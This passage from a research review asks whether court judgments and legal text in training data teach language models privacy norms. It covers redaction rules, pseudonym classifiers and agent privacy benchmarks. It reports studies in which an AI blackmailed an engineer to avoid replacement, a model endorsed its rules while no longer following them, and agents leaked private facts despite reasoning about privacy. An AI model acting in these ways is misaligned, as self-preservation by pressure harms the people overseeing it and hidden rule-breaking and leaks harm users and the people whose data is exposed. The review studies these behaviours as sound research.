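The model with early reflections followed the constitution best. It also chose the risky option in unfamiliar moral dilemmas about 18 points less often than the ordinary model. The midtraining version did no better than the ordinary model on these dilemmas, but it resisted attempts to trick it into harmful answers at least as well as the early version. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens, early reflections improved the dilemma score by only about 2 points. A small experiment on legal text could likewise miss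 an effect that would appear at a larger scale.

These results seem to conflict with the success of late training in *Alignment Pretraining*. One possible explanation is that text introduced late in training can teach behaviour that it describes closely, while wider changes in values need earlier or more varied exposure. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly.

Most of the improvement on the dilemmas disappeared when Minder and colleagues used the original answers from their conversation datasets in post-training, rather than answers that matched the reflections. They also trained the finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching. This weakened every model's values, but the models with early reflections kept their lead. Replaying 3,000 safety examples alongside the chemistry restored most of what all the models had lost.

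Minder and colleagues also trained a version of their smaller model on reflections in the third person. It followed the constitution about as well as an ordinary model, even though it trained on similar moral commentary. This suggests that judicial writing may not shape an assistant much, because a judgment is also commentary on somebody else's conduct. *Story Imprinting*, however, used third-person stories and suggests that such text can have an effect. Its subtitle suggests that assistants absorb traits from human characters they resemble, and it is unclear whether a helpful chatbot resembles a judge enough for this to happen.

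### Documents that state a model's norms

Some developers now train their models on documents they commission to explain how those models should behave. Anthropic's constitution sets out the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. In a test where an AI could blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good results. But this later training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was a weak test of how durable the documents' effect is.

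The same researchers compared documents with question-and-answer versions of the same content. The documents taught facts about the constitution better, but their advantage was smaller on open-ended questions about the model's values. In other experiments, training on examples in which the assistant avoided misconduct reduced the misconduct rate from 22 to 15 per cent, while examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3 per cent.

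Judicial opinions also give reasons, which makes them more promising than statutes as a source of norms. But in the Anthropic experiment the assistant explained its own choices, whereas a judge who explains why a newspaper may not name a witness is reasoning about someone else's conduct.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested documents about rules more severely in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a trading world and a charter for assigning ships' crews fairly, without regard to cost. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers that follow the charter, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the cheapest choice agreed. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

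Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured the cheaper crew cut the rate to 13 per cent. The model still recited and endorsed the charter in conversation but had lost the tendency to follow it, so a developer who only asked it about the charter would have noticed nothing wrong.

Baines and colleagues also checked whether documents could teach rules that never came up in the fine-tuning examples. The model trained on the documents followed these rules 53 per cent of the time, against 19 per cent for a model trained on unrelated text. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. The improvement shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of these rules with general descriptions. If this result carries over to law, judgments should affect a model's behaviour more than statutes do, because judgments consist largely of rules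 applied to cases and statutes contain few worked examples.

No published experiment appears to compare commissioned documents of this kind with ordinary text that carries the same norms. Baines and colleagues' comparison text, for example, was unrelated to the charter. So we can't say how many court judgments about privacy would have the same effect as a given number of documents telling a model to protect privacy.

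### How the doses compare with legal text

The experiments differ widely in how much text they added and how closely that text matched the test. For comparison, the last row of the table covers the court decisions used to train Comma v0.1-1T, the model built from the Common Pile.

| Added text | Tokens | Share of training text | What it described | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-behaved AIs, throughout | 5.5 billion | About 1% | AIs in dilemmas like those tested | Most of the effect remained |
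| Well-behaved AIs, continued pretraining | 0.5 billion | 50% of that stage, 0.09% overall | AIs in dilemmas like those tested | Most of the effect remained |
| Animal-welfare documents | About 5 million | All of the added stage | Concern for animals as good practice | No significant advantage after 5,000 examples |
| First-person reflections | 2.7 billion | 0.55% | An assistant's values | Weaker, but still ahead |
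| Invented charter | 190 million | 50% of that stage | AI dispatchers doing the tested task | 164 opposing examples reversed the preference |
| Court decisions in Comma | About 19 billion | 1.9% | Judges deciding human disputes | Not tested |

Court decisions made up a larger share of Comma's training text than the added documents did in *Alignment Pretraining* or the reflections did in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, so the amount of legal text is not an obvious obstacle to its affecting a model's behavior.

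But most of a judgment is unrelated to any particular norm a researcher might test. If one token in a hundred in the court decisions concerned whether to name somebody, that would be 190 million tokens. Baines and colleagues used as many for their charter, but those made up half of a short training stage, while these would be only about 0.02 per cent of Comma's training text. The court passages would also be inconsistent, since courts name most adults and protect the identities of only some people, whereas the commissioned documents consistently favoured the same behaviour.

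In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned assistants on harmful answers about medicine, finance or sport. The harmful behaviour spread more readily to new subjects within the same task, such as giving advice, than to new tasks on the same subject. If pretraining text works similarly, court judgments should affect how a model drafts a court order more than how it advises a tenant, even though both tasks involve law.

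The effects of ordinary text are harder to judge. Tice and colleagues found that removing web documents about AI from the pretraining data lowered misaligned choices by about 10 points after post-training, so text can matter even if it wasn't written for training. But those documents were about AI, which makes them much more direct evidence of how an AI behaves than a court ruling on a disputed will.

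Legal text therefore probably teaches a model legal rules and the style of court documents, and affects its conduct when a task looks like court work. It could also change how an assistant handles a private email, but that change would probably be small and easy for post-training to reverse. The change would be most likely to last where post-training doesn't address the matter or pushes the same way. Continued pretraining on legal or regulatory text, which researchers have tried with company filings, should have a stronger effect because such text makes up a larger share of the training data, although it is no more directly about how an assistant should behave.

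## What do courts and agencies remove before they publish?

American federal courts name most adult litigants and require lawyers to remove only a short list of details from court records, such as birth dates and children's names. Judges can order more protection in a particular case.

### Details that most systems protect

Henderson and colleagues compared the rules of American federal courts and agencies with those of courts in Germany, Canada and China. Nearly all of the rules protect the identities of minors, and all of them normally prohibit publishing birth dates, financial account numbers and identity numbers, such as US social security numbers.

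Most of these details are easy to find because they look much the same in every document. A computer program can spot a nine-digit social security number without knowing what the case is about. Children's names are harder to find because a name doesn't show the person's age.

American states don't all follow the consensus. Alabama modelled its civil rule on the federal one in 2012 but left out the parts on birth dates and minors' initials, according to the committee comments in *Chapter 3 · Pleadings and Motions*. Other Alabama rules may still protect children, for example in juvenile courts. The Texas rule, in *Part II · Rules of Practice in District and County Courts*, protects more than the federal one, also covering driver's licence numbers, passport numbers and home addresses. A corpus of state and federal records therefore mixes several standards, and a model has no simple way to infer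 which one applied to a given document.

### The federal rule and its exceptions

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 5.2 lists what people must redact from documents they file in civil lawsuits, and EDRM's *Rule 5.2* reproduces the current list. The rule for criminal cases, shown in the Fourth Circuit's *Rule 49.1. Privacy Protection For Filings Made with the Court*, is nearly identical but also covers home addresses. The Judicial Conference's *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026) would tighten both rules in December 2028 at the earliest. The table shows how much of each detail a filer may include.

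| Detail | Civil cases now | Criminal cases now | Proposed for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social security or individual taxpayer number | Last four digits | Last four digits | Nothing |
| Employer identification number | Not expressly covered | Not expressly covered | Nothing |
| Birth date | Year | Year | No change |
| Minor's name | Initials | Initials | Pseudonym |
| Financial account number | Last four digits | Last four digits | No change |
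| Home address | Not covered | City and state | No change |

The committee that made the civil proposal concluded that even part of a Social Security number is useful to identity thieves. Bankruptcy courts have special needs, so they would still allow the last four digits.

The Department of Justice suggested the change for minors, warning that people who sexually exploit children sometimes follow federal criminal filings to identify and contact victims. Initials give them a clue to the child's name that a pseudonym would not. The committee also recommends gender-neutral pseudonyms where feasible, because a child's gender can narrow the search when a filing names the adults around the child. If the proposal succeeds, filings from before and after 2028 will follow the same privacy norm in different ways, and a model that had learned only to write "J.D." would have learned a convention the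 courts had dropped.

Rule 5.2 has several exemptions. Filers need not redact the official record of a state-court case or an agency proceeding, so a state trial record containing a child's full name can enter a federal file. They may give a full account number when it identifies property that the government wants to seize. People who challenge their detention or conviction without a lawyer are also exempt. Anyone who files their own details unredacted and not under seal gives up the rule's protection for them.

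A lawyer who redacts a filing under this rule may still give the court the missing details, either in an unredacted copy filed under seal or in a sealed list that matches each detail with a label used in the public version. Redaction therefore limits who may read a fact, but the judge can still see it.

The committee note on PACER, the federal courts' online records service, says that clerks don't have to check filings for redactions and that lawyers and their clients are responsible for making them. It also warns that personal information the rule doesn't cover, such as driver's licence numbers, will go online unless someone asks for more protection.

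The duty to redact in Rule 5.2 applies to people who file documents, and its wording doesn't cover the opinions judges write. Judges often protect the same people anyway, by practice. In *Doe v. Menefee*, which the Judicial Conference cites, a federal appeals court noted that the surnames of victims who had been minors were missing from the record throughout the case. The rule's limit matters here because the court text in the Common Pile consists of decisions, not filings.

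### Names and old convictions

Countries differ on whether published judgments should name the parties. Henderson and colleagues found that American, Canadian and Chinese courts name them in ordinary civil cases, while German courts remove all identifying information from the judgments they publish. Someone reading a German judgment about an unpaid debt can therefore learn how the court resolved the dispute, but not who owed the money.

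The differences are just as large for criminal records. American federal courts almost never remove a criminal case from the public record. Canadian courts can seal most records after a period of good behaviour. German authorities automatically expunge most records, generally five years after the sentence ends, and courts there have fined people for publicising a conviction after that.

According to a 2022 survey by Henderson and colleagues, Chinese courts had begun to publish the names of criminal defendants by 2016. The survey may not reflect Chinese practice today.

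These rules reflect different views of what open courts are for. If the purpose is to let citizens watch how judges use their power, a judgment without names may serve almost as well. Names matter more if citizens also want to check whether a judge favours friends, or whether a landlord keeps losing the same kind of case. But publishing names can harm people such as a tenant who lost one case years ago, because their next landlord can look it up.

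Norms about names therefore vary across legal text. A model trained on the court decisions in the German Commons should rarely be exposed to a private litigant's name, while American decisions would expose it to full names in most cases.

### Decisions that depend on the case

Some facts need protection in one case but not in another, so the federal rules give judges discretion. A judge with good cause can order extra redactions or stop the public from reading a document online. A judge can also seal a filing, then later unseal it or order a redacted version for the public.

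Someone who wants to sue as "Jane Doe" must usually persuade the judge that the case is exceptional. The Judicial Conference quotes a test that two federal appeals courts use. It allows anonymity in three situations:

- the case involves highly sensitive and personal matters;
- the person faces a real danger of physical harm;
- naming the person would cause the very injury that the lawsuit is about.

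The last of these would apply if a patient sued to stop a clinic from revealing a diagnosis, since suing under their own name could reveal it first. A risk of embarrassment is not enough. Judges weigh the person's reasons against the public's interest in open courts, and consider whether the person is a victim, a witness or a party.

Henderson and colleagues report that American courts generally allow people who allege sexual assault to use pseudonyms. Reason's *Fifth Circuit on Pseudonymity of Libel Defendant* (2026) concerns a harder case, in which a woman who alleged an assault was the defendant in a libel suit. In such a suit, the defendant's privacy conflicts with the plaintiff's wish to clear their name in public. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that courts apply the standards for pseudonyms and sealing inconsistently, that people misuse these standards, and that the remaining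 details of a case may still identify someone.

A child involved in a lawsuit may turn 18 before it ends. The federal rules don't expressly protect people after they turn 18, though judges often order the protection to continue. Texas protects anyone who was a minor when the suit began.

American agencies tend to reveal less than the courts do. The Department of Justice keeps immigration applications from public view, and applications for Social Security disability benefits are also withheld. Decisions about veterans' benefits are published without the veterans' names. Henderson and colleagues cite a federal regulation, 8 CFR 208.6, that restricts the disclosure of information about claims for asylum or for protection under the Convention Against Torture, except when a criminal proceeding is involved.

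Some published decisions of the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews the rulings of immigration judges, give the applicant's full name in the title, while others replace it with initials in the form "Matter of A-B-C-". Initials help protect asylum seekers, since the people they fled can read the decisions too.

Even agencies that handle similar facts can differ in what they remove. Henderson and colleagues ran a health-information detector on every decision in their collection from two disability boards, one for veterans and one for injured federal workers. It found dates in 99 per cent of the decisions. It found a physician's name in about 26 per cent of the workers' decisions but only 0.36 per cent of the veterans'. The researchers suggest that fraud by physicians is more common in workers' compensation, which gives the public more reason to know the physicians' names. They did not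 test this explanation, but the gap shows that a doctor's name isn't simply private or public. Whether to publish it depends on the doctor's role and on what readers might need to check.

A fact can also keep its protection after it has become public elsewhere, because the courts are limiting what they add to a person's exposure. A lawyer in a federal case must reduce a birth date to the year even if the full date is on the person's website. When judges decide whether to seal a record, some consider whether the information is already available, but other circumstances can still justify sealing it.

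### Slurs and quoted abuse

Courts have a list of private details to remove, but no similar list of offensive words. Professional rules in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom instead prohibit judges and lawyers from using openly biased speech in their own voices. Henderson and colleagues report that judges and lawyers are routinely sanctioned for racist epithets. Most of these incidents involve spoken remarks or conduct outside court, so judgments contain little record of them.

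Opposing lawyers help enforce the rules in written filings. If one side's brief contained a slur, the other side would have good reason to complain to the judge. Henderson and colleagues therefore expect slurs in modern legal writing to appear mostly in quotations. They could not measure how much prejudice remains in subtler forms.

Courts leave quoted abuse in because it is often the evidence. Suppose an employee sues over what a supervisor called her. The judge has to decide whether the words were bad enough to break the law, and a reader who sees only "an offensive remark" can't check that decision. Judges commonly spell out such words for accuracy, and sometimes to persuade the reader. Some people object because the words may hurt readers whatever the judge's purpose.

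The professional rules therefore separate using a slur from mentioning one, but they do much less about prejudice in polite language. Legal text can meet the profession's current standard for open abuse and still contain a good deal of bias. For example, a judge can rely on a stereotype about how a real victim would behave without writing a word that would bring a complaint. Old judgments also contain terms that courts accepted at the time but that are now slurs.

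### How often redaction fails

The best available count of court documents containing social security numbers comes from a 2015 study by the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts. According to a 2022 letter from US Senator Ron Wyden, the Center examined 3.9 million court records from one month in 2013 and found 5,437 documents with at least one social security number, or about one in 700. If that month was typical, people were filing around 65,000 such documents a year.

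The one-in-700 figure doesn't measure how often lawyers break the rule. Most court documents would never have contained a social security number, so the failure rate among documents that needed redaction must be higher. But some of the 5,437 documents may have lawfully included a number, because the rule has exemptions and people can waive its protection. To measure compliance, researchers would also have to count the documents from which someone removed a number.

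Unredacted Social Security numbers are also the easiest failures to count, because a program can search for them. To count exposed children's names, a program would have to determine which names belong to children. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often filers expose minors' names, and the part of the rule that protects those names is the most relevant to whether a model learns to withhold names.

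Congress requires the judiciary to report every two years on whether its privacy rules work. By the time of Wyden's letter, the courts had produced only three reports, in 2009, 2011 and 2022. The judiciary reported again in 2024, and in September 2026 its rules committee sent the next report to the Judicial Conference (2026) for approval. Wyden's complaint led to the proposal to remove social security numbers entirely, and the committee voted unanimously to publish that proposal for comment.

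Evidence from state courts is patchier. Martines (2020), a reporter for Pittsburgh's *Tribune-Review*, found unredacted taxpayer numbers in federal tax liens, which are claims on the property of someone who owes tax, on the website of the Allegheny County civil courts. Many were social security numbers, and the others belonged to businesses. The site held nearly 24,000 of these liens from 1997 to 2010, though the newspaper estimated only that hundreds of social security numbers could be among them. The county had bought redaction software in 2012 but hadn't redacted the older documents.

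This example covers one kind of document in one county, so it can't be used to estimate a rate for state courts in general. It does show that a record's date matters, because a corpus builder who collects an archive gets documents that predate the current rules, and the court may never have revised them to comply.

### Practical obscurity

When court records were kept on paper, a stranger who wanted to read somebody's divorce file had to know that it existed, travel to the right courthouse and ask a clerk for it. This difficulty protected people's privacy even without a rule. Lawyers call it practical obscurity, meaning that a record is open to anyone but so hard to find that few people ever see it. Courts could leave sensitive facts in public files partly for this reason.

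Rule 5.2 deliberately preserves some of this obscurity in social security and immigration cases. The parties and their lawyers can read the whole file online. Anyone else can read it at the courthouse, but online they can see only the list of filings and the court's own orders and opinions. Because online access is limited, the ordinary redaction requirement doesn't apply to the filings in these cases, so the courthouse file can contain a person's full birth date.

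A corpus built from online records therefore leaves out most of the medical evidence and asylum testimony but includes the judges' opinions. This protects privacy only partly, because an opinion on a disability claim may describe the claimant's illnesses at length, and anyone can read it online.

Journalists have reason to object to the limit because it makes immigration cases hard to follow from a distance. The Northern District of California's *Seeking Public Comment on Proposed Changes to Access to Records* (2026) invited comments on a new local rule for electronic access to immigration records. The judges proposed the rule after a request from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which defends journalists' access to information.

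Other federal filings have very little obscurity left. In *Protecting Personal Identifiers Within Court Filed Documents*, Domurad (2024) warned lawyers that legal and business platforms increasingly download documents as soon as they are filed. Sealing a document the next morning doesn't remove the copies those platforms have already made.

Training corpora also contain copies of these documents. Henderson and colleagues ask anyone who wants material removed from Pile of Law to have the original publisher change it first, and then they update their own version. In exceptional cases, they will consider acting even if the publisher refuses. Updating the dataset does not change models already trained on the old version.

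## Can a model learn from legal text when to withhold a name?

Small models trained on court records can learn to predict when a court is likely to replace a name with initials or "Jane Doe". No published experiment appears to test whether learning this makes a text-generating model more careful about whom it names. The most direct evidence comes from three 2022 experiments on Pile of Law. Since then, researchers have built software that anonymises judgments, trained models on privacy statutes and tested how AI agents handle private facts.

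### Initials in immigration appeals

Henderson and colleagues used the published decisions of the Board of Immigration Appeals, which name some applicants and give only initials for others. They split the decisions into paragraphs and masked the words that refer to the applicant, such as "respondent". They labelled a paragraph "pseudonym" if the decision's title used initials. They then trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to predict the label from the masked paragraph.

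The classifier reached an F1 of about 80 per cent on paragraphs outside its training set. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of the classifier's "pseudonym" predictions that are right and recall *R* is the share of true pseudonym paragraphs that it finds. Suppose 100 paragraphs come from decisions with initials, and the classifier labels 90 paragraphs "pseudonym", 76 of them correctly. Its precision is 84 per cent, its recall is 76 per cent and its F1 is 80 per cent.

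How good this score is depends on how common initials are. If two-thirds of the paragraphs came from decisions with initials, a program that always answered "pseudonym" would also score 80 per cent. If only a third did, it would score 50 per cent. The classifier could also have used clues unrelated to privacy. For example, because the Board's practice changed over the years, a citation to a recent case could have helped by hinting at the paragraph's date.

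The researchers used a perturbation test to find out what the classifier responded to, changing one feature of the input and measuring the change in the output. They took short biographies unconnected with immigration, removed names and pronouns, and added an opening sentence that described the person as an asylum seeker or refugee, a victim of torture, a non-violent offender or a violent offender. For instance, if the asylum sentence raised the predicted chance of a pseudonym from 30 to 50 per cent, its effect would be 20 percentage points. The asylum and torture sentences triggered pseudonym predictions more readily than the offender sentences did.

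This pattern fits the federal regulation on asylum records and its exception for criminal proceedings. It also shows that what the classifier learned carries over to text that looks nothing like a Board decision. But the classifier may have learned only which words tend to appear alongside initials. A sentence about a lawyer who represents asylum seekers would have been a useful control, since it uses the same vocabulary but gives no reason to hide the lawyer's name.

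Henderson and colleagues also looked for individual words that predict initials, using a statistical method that controls for the year of the decision. Many of the words concerned asylum. "Money", for example, always referred to extortion threats against applicants, and "poor" to conditions in their home countries. Other words concerned immigration status or a person's mental competency to take part in proceedings. Some related to criminal proceedings, which is hard to reconcile with the weak effect of crime in the perturbation test. General legal vocabulary also predicted initials, which the researchers took as a sign that the method had not removed every confounding factor.

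### "Jane Doe" or an ordinary name

In the next experiment, the researchers tested two models without training them on the task. One was the BERT-type model that they had pretrained on Pile of Law, and the other was a standard BERT model of similar size. The researchers collected about 500 paragraphs from court opinions in which someone appears as "Jane Doe" or "Jane Roe". For each paragraph, they made 100 alternatives by replacing the pseudonym with names drawn according to their frequency in the 1990 US census. They then checked which version each model gave a higher probability.

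Models of this type fill in blanks, so they don't directly give the probability of a whole sentence. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) describes a substitute, which is to hide each token in turn, record the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, and add up the results. The table shows this calculation for "Jane Doe sued the hospital" and the same sentence about Mary Smith, using invented probabilities.

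| Hidden word | Probability, Jane Doe | Logarithm | Probability, Mary Smith | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 0.10 | −2.3 | 0.02 | −3.9 |
| Surname | 0.40 | −0.9 | 0.01 | −4.6 |
| sued | 0.20 | −1.6 | 0.20 | −1.6 |
| the | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.90 | −0.1 |
| hospital | 0.05 | −3.0 | 0.05 | −3.0 |
| Total | | −7.9 | | −13.2 |

The "Jane Doe score" is the difference between the totals, here 5.3. If standard BERT gave the same pair a difference of 2.3, the legal model's preference for "Jane Doe" would be 3 points stronger, roughly the gap Henderson and colleagues found on the real pseudonym paragraphs. With natural logarithms, a 3-point gap means that the legal model favoured "Jane Doe" over the sampled names about 20 times as much as standard BERT did.

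Some of this gap reflects a general tendency to use "Jane Doe" more often. When the researchers repeated the test on ordinary biographies, where nobody needs a pseudonym, the legal model was again slightly more likely to use it. They report that the model's advantage on the court paragraphs remained after they adjusted for this tendency.

Biographies are a weak control, however, because they differ from court opinions in many ways. The legal model may have learned that "Jane Doe" belongs in court opinions without learning which litigants need protection. To find out, the researchers would need paragraphs from opinions that name the parties, such as opinions in ordinary disputes over building contracts. If the legal model preferred "Jane Doe" just as strongly there, it would have learned only the style of court opinions.

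The scoring method may also distort the comparison. *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) shows that it inflates scores for words outside a model's vocabulary. A model splits such a word into pieces, and when the researcher hides one piece, the others make it easier to predict. Many surnames are rare enough to be affected. The two models also have different vocabularies and so split names differently, which could have widened or narrowed the 3-point gap.

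### A medical privacy filter on two agencies' decisions

The remaining experiment, the comparison of two disability boards, involved no learning. Henderson and colleagues ran their medical privacy filter on about 840,000 veterans' decisions and 28,000 workers' decisions. The filter detects details that count as identifying under HIPAA, the main US law on health information, which binds neither board. It flagged nearly every decision. Besides dates, it found the names of medical facilities in 96 per cent of the veterans' decisions and all of the workers' decisions.

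Deleting everything the filter flagged would ruin the documents. Many veterans' appeals depend on whether an illness began during military service, and a reader can't follow that argument without dates. Developers who clean legal text with tools made for hospitals therefore risk removing facts that readers need.

The boards' very different rates of naming physicians show that the text reflects each agency's own habits, some of which are not in any statute. Since August 2006, the Department of Labor has avoided naming claimants in the decisions it posts online, and it says that no law requires this. A model could learn such a practice from the decisions but not from statutes. The researchers did not train a model to test this.

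Henderson and colleagues present all three experiments as demonstrations meant to start a line of research. They wanted to build better filters for training data, and a classifier that recognises when a court would use initials is already useful for that. The experiments provide much less evidence about how an assistant would behave, because the immigration classifier only outputs a label and the "Jane Doe" test ranks names that the researchers supplied. Neither model had to write an answer for a user and decide whether to include a name.

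### Software that anonymises judgments

Many courts outside the United States have a practical use for this kind of learning because they remove names from every judgment they publish. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court handles about 7,000 cases a year, and its staff anonymise the rulings using software that suggests what to remove. A list of names isn't enough because staff must, for instance, remove "Zurich" when it is part of an insurance company's name but keep it when it means the city.

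In *Automatic Anonymization of Swiss Federal Supreme Court Rulings* (2023), Niklaus, Mamié and colleagues trained several models on 119,156 rulings in which paralegals had marked the material to remove. A general multilingual BERT model found 83.8 per cent of this material, with an F1 of 87.1, while a model pretrained on Swiss legal text found 92.6 per cent, with an F1 of 92.4. Recall, the share of material found, matters most because the court may publish a name that the software misses, whereas a false alarm takes only a moment of a paralegal's time.

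Legal pretraining as such did not produce most of this gain. A model pretrained on legal text from many countries reached an F1 of only 87.9, and the German, French and Italian legal models each beat their general counterparts by less than one point. The Swiss model probably did better because its pretraining text was so close to the task. The general and legal models also came from different model families, and Niklaus and colleagues had the resources for only one training run for each, so small differences may be noise.

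The Swiss model's advantage disappeared when the software replaced every detected name throughout the ruling, which catches names that a model detects in one sentence but misses in another. This step raised the general model's recall to 95.0 per cent and its F1 to 90.2, compared with 94.9 and 88.6 for the Swiss model. *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) says the earlier project raised the recall of the court's system from 83 to 93 per cent, figures that match the results without document-wide replacement. Human anonymisers still make the final decisions.

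*GiusBERTo* (Salierno, Bertè and colleagues, 2024) describes a BERT-type model trained on decisions of the Italian Court of Auditors to find names, dates and places that need removal. The model classified 97 per cent of tokens correctly. But most tokens in a judgment are ordinary words that nobody would remove, so a program that removed nothing would also have high accuracy. Recall would be a better guide to how many people the model exposes.

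These systems show that a model can learn a court's anonymisation practice well enough to help the staff who carry it out. But they learned it from thousands of marked examples, and they apply it only when someone asks for an anonymised judgment. In pretraining, a language model is trained on only the published version, from which the court has already removed the names.

### Privacy as a fitting flow of information

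A court that anonymises a judgment decides what the general public may read. An assistant deals with many more kinds of recipient, including a user's manager, doctor and friends. Many researchers now describe the difference using contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. On this view, a disclosure violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of a medical record, which a patient may reasonably share with a physician but would not expect a bank's loan officer to see.

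The theory describes each flow of information by five features: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it passes, such as consent or confidentiality (the "transmission principle"). Changing any one of them can make an acceptable disclosure unacceptable. For example, an asylum applicant tells a judge about being tortured. If the Board then publishes the decision, the information and the person it is about stay the same, but the recipients now include the torturers.

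This suggests a limit on what published court records can teach a model. The records contain many types of information about many kinds of people, but the sender is nearly always a court or a litigant and the recipient is nearly always the public. Few show a colleague deciding what to leave out of an email. A model could learn the courts' norm perfectly and still have little guidance on whether to tell a manager about a job applicant's illness.

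### Training on a privacy law

Privacy statutes cover more kinds of recipient. HIPAA's Privacy Rule, for example, sets out when a hospital may give information to a patient, an insurer or the police. In *GoldCoin*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of teaching the rule to four small chat models. They trained one version of each model on the text of the rule. They trained the other versions on 309 short cases written by GPT-4, each built around one provision and specifying the features that contextual integrity calls for. Some of these versions learned to give only the verdict, while others learned to identify the sender, recipient and other features first, then find the provision, then give the verdict.

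The researchers tested the models on 107 real court cases involving HIPAA. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each version correctly judged whether the law permitted the disclosure.

| Training | MPT-7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 56.1 | 50.5 | 65.4 |
| Text of the rule | 39.3 | 43.0 | 53.3 | 68.2 |
| Cases with verdicts only | 66.4 | 62.6 | 53.3 | 73.8 |
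| Cases with reasoning | 69.2 | 79.4 | 75.7 | 76.6 |

Giving the models the rule made two of them worse and improved the other two by less than 3 points. Fan and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B became too likely to answer that the law forbade a disclosure. Cases with reasoning helped all four models. This agrees with the experiments on invented rules, in which models learned more from worked examples than from general descriptions. It is another reason to expect models to learn more from judgments than from statutes.

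The comparison somewhat favours the cases because, unlike the bare rule, they gave the models practice at the test. Even the verdict-only versions did as well as or better than the versions trained on the rule. The cases were also synthetic and much tidier than real judgments, each built to illustrate a single provision. The models only had to judge disclosures that other people had made.

Later researchers have used reinforcement learning. *Context Reasoner* (2025) reports that rewarding correct judgments under HIPAA and two European laws, the GDPR and the AI Act, improved legal reasoning and general abilities. The method does not address what a model should do when the laws conflict. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) uses rewards to train models for contextual integrity and finds that what larger models learn generally transfers better to outside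 tests. Both methods train the desired behaviour directly, so neither result shows what a model would learn from legal text alone.

### Knowing the norm and acting on it

A model that can recognise an improper disclosure may still make one. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured this gap with 493 situations in which sharing a fact would violate a privacy norm. The norms came from 15 sets of US rules, research on vulnerable groups, and suggestions from paid participants. GPT-4 then expanded each situation into a short story and a record of an AI agent at work, ending just before the agent sends a message or makes a post.

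In one example, John asks an agent to help him email his manager. The agent has looked through John's files and found that he is talking to other companies about a new job. For situations like this, the researchers asked each model whether it would be acceptable to share the fact, and separately had it write the message. The table gives the results in per cent. The last column is for a prompt that told the model to protect privacy.

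| Model | Correct answers | Messages that leaked | Leaked despite privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.6 | 26.4 | 24.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.8 | 38.3 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.3 | 36.5 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.4 | 21.3 | 20.5 |

Claude 3 Sonnet answered almost every question correctly and still leaked the fact in more than a third of its messages. Llama 3 8B failed most of the questions and leaked least. Some of its caution was unhelpful, though, and some was only apparent, as when it left the sensitive details out of a message but invited the recipient to look at the user's notes. Shao and colleagues also found that a model could mention privacy in the reasoning it wrote before acting and then leak the information anyway.

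The gap is real but partly a product of the test. The correct answer to every question was "no", so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100 per cent. The agent records came from GPT-4, and the other models wrote only the last step. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) likewise notes that *PrivacyLens* supplies all the context in advance and scores a single action. A model that searched for the information itself might never have opened the sensitive file, or might have found more to leak.

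For legal text, the result means a model's correct answers about Rule 5.2 or asylum confidentiality are poor evidence of how it will write. The same caution applies to *GoldCoin*, which tested models only on judging disclosures, not on making them.

### What current agents disclose

Newer tests let agents find the information and carry out the whole task. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simulated office work and found violation rates between 15.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.9 per cent for Grok-3. Models that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to leak more. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents that work across email, calendars and other personal applications, and found that 12 leaked in more than half of the scenarios.

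*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large test, gave 12 agents 936 tasks in applications such as Gmail, Slack and Google Docs. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on a job candidate. The agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, finds a background check and includes it in the message to the hiring manager. The researchers checked each forbidden disclosure against one of seven privacy laws, but did not show the agents the law.

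Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code had the lowest leak rate, at 32.5 per cent of tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software had the highest, at 94.4 per cent. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked, so these figures don't estimate how often agents leak in everyday use and are better suited to comparing agents. The software around the model also matters, since Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6 per cent of the same tasks when it ran in a different framework, OpenClaw.

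The agents protected some kinds of information much better than others. On average they leaked 17.1 per cent of the credit card details and 29.4 per cent of the social security numbers they were supposed to protect, but 76.5 per cent of booking details and 84.7 per cent of personal preferences. They broke the US law on education records most often, by disclosing facts such as a student's past performance. They complied better with the laws on health and credit records.

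These agents therefore handle the fixed identifiers on a court's redaction list better than facts whose sensitivity depends on the setting. The study doesn't show that legal text caused this, because Guo and colleagues did not vary what any model had trained on, and web pages, safety training and companies' own policies all treat a credit card number as secret. Some of the tasks derive from court cases, but the cases served only as test material.

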